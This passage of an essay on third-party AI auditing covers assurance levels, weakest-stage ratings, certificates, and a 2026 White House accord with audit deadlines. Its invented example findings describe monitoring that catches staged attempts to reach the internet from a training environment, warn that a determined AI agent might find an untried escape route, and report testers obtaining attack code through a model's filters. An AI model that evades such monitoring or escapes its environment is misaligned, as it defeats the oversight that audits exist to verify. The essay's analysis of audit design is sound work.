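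The calculation also leaves out whatever the ten claims don't cover. All of them could be true while the company's model weights sat on a badly protected server. Brundage and colleagues want researchers to develop an "organizational safety and security case", an argument that would combine findings about the whole company. There is not yet a standard way to get from a list of findings to a verdict on a company.

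### The weakest stage sets the rating

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) divides a system's development and use into five stages, from deciding its purpose to monitoring it after release. The assessor interviews people involved at each stage and collects documents, data and code. For each of 41 topics, the assessor then grades both the process and the outcome as Lagging, Basic, Intermediate or Industry-Leading.

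These 82 grades determine a rating from 1 to 4 for each stage:

| Rating | Meaning | When a stage gets it |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | The assessor did not have enough access | At least one topic was impossible to grade |
| **2** | The system falls short of basic industry expectations | At least one grade is Lagging |
| **3** | The system meets basic expectations but not best practice | The lowest grade is Basic |
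| **4** | The system meets best practice | Every grade is Intermediate or better |

The whole system then gets the rating of its weakest stage, so good results in one area can't hide a serious problem in another. Graydon and Holloway examined one method that let engineers dilute a neglected hazard by splitting up the others. That wouldn't work here, because additional good grades don't raise the system's rating.

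The rule is strict, though. If each of the 82 grades had an independent 98% chance of being Intermediate or better, only 19% of systems would get a 4. An excellent assistant whose developer forgot to document one stage could get the same 2 as an assistant that was Lagging in everything. The report template includes every grade and specific recommendations, so someone who read the report could tell the two apart, but someone who saw only the overall rating could not.

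The scale also mixes two kinds of measurement, because the step from 1 to 2 depends on the assessor's access and the later steps depend on the quality of the system and the work behind it. A system rated 1 could therefore be better than one rated 4. This is useful in practice because a developer that withholds documents gets the lowest rating, so it gains nothing by hiding a fault.

Kim and colleagues tried the framework on a business's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. Their interviews revealed useful information that testing the models alone would have missed. The business had built its tool partly to show that it was doing something with AI, and a designer said the team had made "something that no one was asking for". But the researchers did not collect data on outcomes, such as how well the models performed, and under a strict reading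 of their own rules both tools would get a 1.

They also interviewed six experts, most of whom thought the framework was sound. One said it was less applicable to general-purpose AI, which is a serious limitation for frontier models. Another could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsored the university centre that helped fund the research.

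In the template, the assessor gives the date and lists the interviews and documents behind the opinion. The template has no place for an expiry date or the uses the opinion covers, so the result is a dated system rating. The assessor could add both limits without changing the method.

### Certificates and letter grades

Several organisations already issue verdicts that a buyer of AI might come across. They are about different things and go out of date in different ways:

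| Verdict | What it is about | Form | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ISO/IEC 42001 certificate** | How an organisation manages its AI | Certificate with a scope statement | Usually three years, with yearly checks |
| **AI Safety Index** | A company's safety practices | Letter grades | Until the next edition |
| **AIUC-1 certification** | An AI agent and the controls around it | Certificate | Retesting every quarter |

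ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard, published in 2023, for *AI management systems*: the policies, responsibilities and procedures that an organisation uses to control its AI work. An outside body can certify that an organisation meets it. The certificate has a scope statement, which for the pharmacy assistant's developer might be:

> The design and support of the dose-checking assistant at the Leeds office.

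The statement limits the certificate to one product and one office, but it doesn't include an error rate. It would also leave out a second office where the company trained the underlying model, so a reader who took the certificate as a verdict on the whole company would make an abstraction error. A three-year certificate is reasonable for a management system, since committees and procedures change slowly, but the developer could replace the model several times before the certificate expired.

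The AI Safety Index comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of powerful AI. A panel of experts grades leading companies on the same list of topics, using public information and the companies' answers to a survey. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, but no company got better than a D for its plans to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe for all of humanity. Under a weakest-stage rule, which caps the overall grade at the lowest topic grade, Anthropic would have received a D at best.

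A hospital can't use a C+ to decide whether to trust an answer about a dose. But the index has an advantage over audits that companies pay for, because a company can't choose a flattering scope or stop the institute from publishing a bad grade. Its weakness is that the panel sees far less of a company's internal evidence than an AAL-2 auditor would.

AIUC-1 is the AI Underwriting Company's standard for AI agents, which the company also insures. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new service that combines AIUC-1 certification with SOC 2, an established examination in which accountants check a company's controls over areas such as security and privacy. The service includes quarterly technical tests of the agent. Quarterly testing suits software much better than a three-year cycle, but if an agent is updated weekly, its latest test could still be obsolete long before the next one.

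An insurer has good reason to want accurate tests because it pays for some of the failures, but it also has reason to want customers to pass, since they may then buy insurance. Buyers should ask to see which tasks, tools and attacks the tests covered, as with any other certificate.

### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan centred on independent audits and strong internal controls. The accord had no dates at first. In December the companies agreed to the following, as Stan reports:

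| By | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| **31 December 2026** | Set up its own model-safety team, engaged an outside auditor, and published a dated plan for technical controls |
| **31 January 2027** | Adopted minimum standards for the controls and, if possible, convened independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord |

The companies have to hire auditors a month before they need standards for the auditors to check. Some may ask their new auditor to help write the standards, and the auditor would then be judging its own work. The month is also barely long enough for the shortest AAL-1 audit, so the board committees probably won't have much outside evidence at their first meeting. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

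The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House's description of the work. The team and the auditor are to "monitor model safety", which could mean almost anything. The controls have a more specific purpose, to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor could turn this into a bounded claim, such as this invented one:

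> From 1 February to 30 April 2027, the company's monitoring detected all 60 of our staged attempts to reach the internet from its training environment, each within 15 minutes.

By the rule of three, 60 detections without a miss would support a claim that the monitoring misses at most 5% of attempts like these. The result would be weaker evidence about a determined AI agent, which might find a route the auditor never tried. The claim would still be far more useful to a board than "we monitored model safety".

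None of the dated commitments requires the auditor to report in this form. They don't specify whether the auditor will produce a level, a list of claims or a private letter to the board, whether it must list what it did not examine, or whether any of the result will be public. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) notes that the accord names no auditors and is not legally binding.

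Auditors have complained about these gaps. Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She describes an evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for a broader endorsement. She wants reports to state their scope, limitations and important findings clearly, and assessors to disclose their business relationships before they start.

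Patrick Sullivan also calls for rules in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026). He argues that a credible audit market protects the public and shields careful auditors from competitors who charge less for poor work.

Desai and Sullivan both have a commercial interest in the outcome. Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, as her article discloses. Sullivan is a vice-president of the audit firm A-LIGN, which advertises ISO 42001 services on the site that carries his staff profile, *Patrick Sullivan*. Strict qualification rules could keep out capable, cheaper auditors as well as incompetent ones.

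In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, written for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, Wheeler (2026) objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. That freedom matters more than whether auditors assign levels to systems or certify bounded claims. If a company can exclude its riskiest model from the audit, an auditor can honestly give either kind of verdict and still miss the main danger.

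Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should be able to change the scope of an audit when they discover something important, and that standard contracts should make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. Payment should never depend on the result. Even then, an auditor may hope that a favourable report will lead to more work.

According to the proposal, auditing rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A firm that audited only the six signatories and charged them equally would get about 17% of its fees from each. It could stay below the limit by finding other clients, or someone other than the companies could pay for the audits. The proposal requires outside payment at AAL-3 and urges progress on alternatives to company payment by the end of 2026, which is also the signatories' deadline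 for hiring their auditors.

### A level with its limits attached

An auditor could combine a level with a bounded claim in a summary short enough for a buyer to read. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its scope, what the auditor left out and why, the assurance level, the conclusions and the reasoning. They also want findings to come with *validity conditions*, facts that must stay true for a finding to keep holding. Here are two invented examples for the same company:

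| | Internet monitoring | Protection against misuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Finding** | Monitoring detected all 60 staged attempts to reach the internet | Testers obtained working attack code in 3 of 12 attempts |
| **Confidence in the finding** | AAL-2 | AAL-2 |
| **Scope** | The main training environment, February to April 2027 | Model version 7 on the public website, with the filters in use on 1 March 2027 |
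| **Not examined** | Finished models that employees use | Research models, customers' own versions, protection of the weights |
| **Holds while** | The network and monitoring software stay the same | The auditor has not confirmed a fix |
| **Expires** | 31 July 2027 | No fixed date |

The two findings have the same level, although one is good news and the other is bad, which shows that the level isn't a grade for safety. The "Not examined" row helps readers spot portfolio blindness and boundary mismatch, and the "Holds while" row deals with configuration drift. An unsafe combination of safe parts is harder to catch because wording alone can't reveal it. Auditors have to test the whole product as people use it.

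Good and bad findings need different rules for when they stop applying. If every finding lapsed as soon as the system changed, a company could erase a bad one by making a trivial change to a filter. A bad finding should therefore stand until the auditor confirms a fix, while a good one should lapse when the system changes unless somebody shows that it still applies.

An expiry date alone isn't enough for a system that changes often. Suppose there is a 10% chance each week of a change large enough to invalidate a finding. The chance that the finding still applies is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, after seven weeks and about 0.4% after a year. A one-year certificate with no validity conditions would be out of date for most of its term, and readers couldn't tell from the certificate that the finding no longer applied.

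Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine how a company is run once or twice a year, review releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use automated monitoring for filters and other settings that may change at any time. Each finding would then need its own expiry date. If a condition for a finding no longer held, the auditor would automatically mark the finding as out of date or lower its assurance level.

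Lowering the assurance level whenever a product changes could confuse people. If a company installed a better filter, the old test results would no longer apply, and the level might fall from AAL-2 to AAL-1 even though the product had become safer. Labeling the product "awaiting retest" would be clearer. The auditor also needs a rule for which changes matter, and there is no agreement on one yet. A strict rule would make findings lapse whenever someone fixed a typo in the model's instructions, while a loose one would leave them in force even after the model was given a new tool.

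A hospital that saved the report as a file would not know if a finding had lapsed. Brundage and colleagues suggest a public website where an oversight body would list each company's lead auditor and latest audit conclusions, and update them after important changes. The summary could link to that page so that a purchasing officer could check the finding before signing a contract.

Their sample conclusion is less helpful. In it, the auditor agrees with the company that "the risk posed by their models is currently low", which covers every model and every risk. Journalists would probably quote that sentence and leave out the scope. A short version of the bounded finding would be safer to repeat: "Monitoring caught all 60 test escapes from the main training environment (AAL-2, valid to July 2027)."

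The public may never see the full report, because parts of it could help thieves or competitors. Brundage and colleagues would let companies publish a summary or a version with the sensitive parts removed. If the company chooses what to remove, it may start with the list of things the auditor did not examine. An auditor can usually write "we did not examine how the company protects its model weights" without revealing a secret, so the contract could require every published version to include that list.
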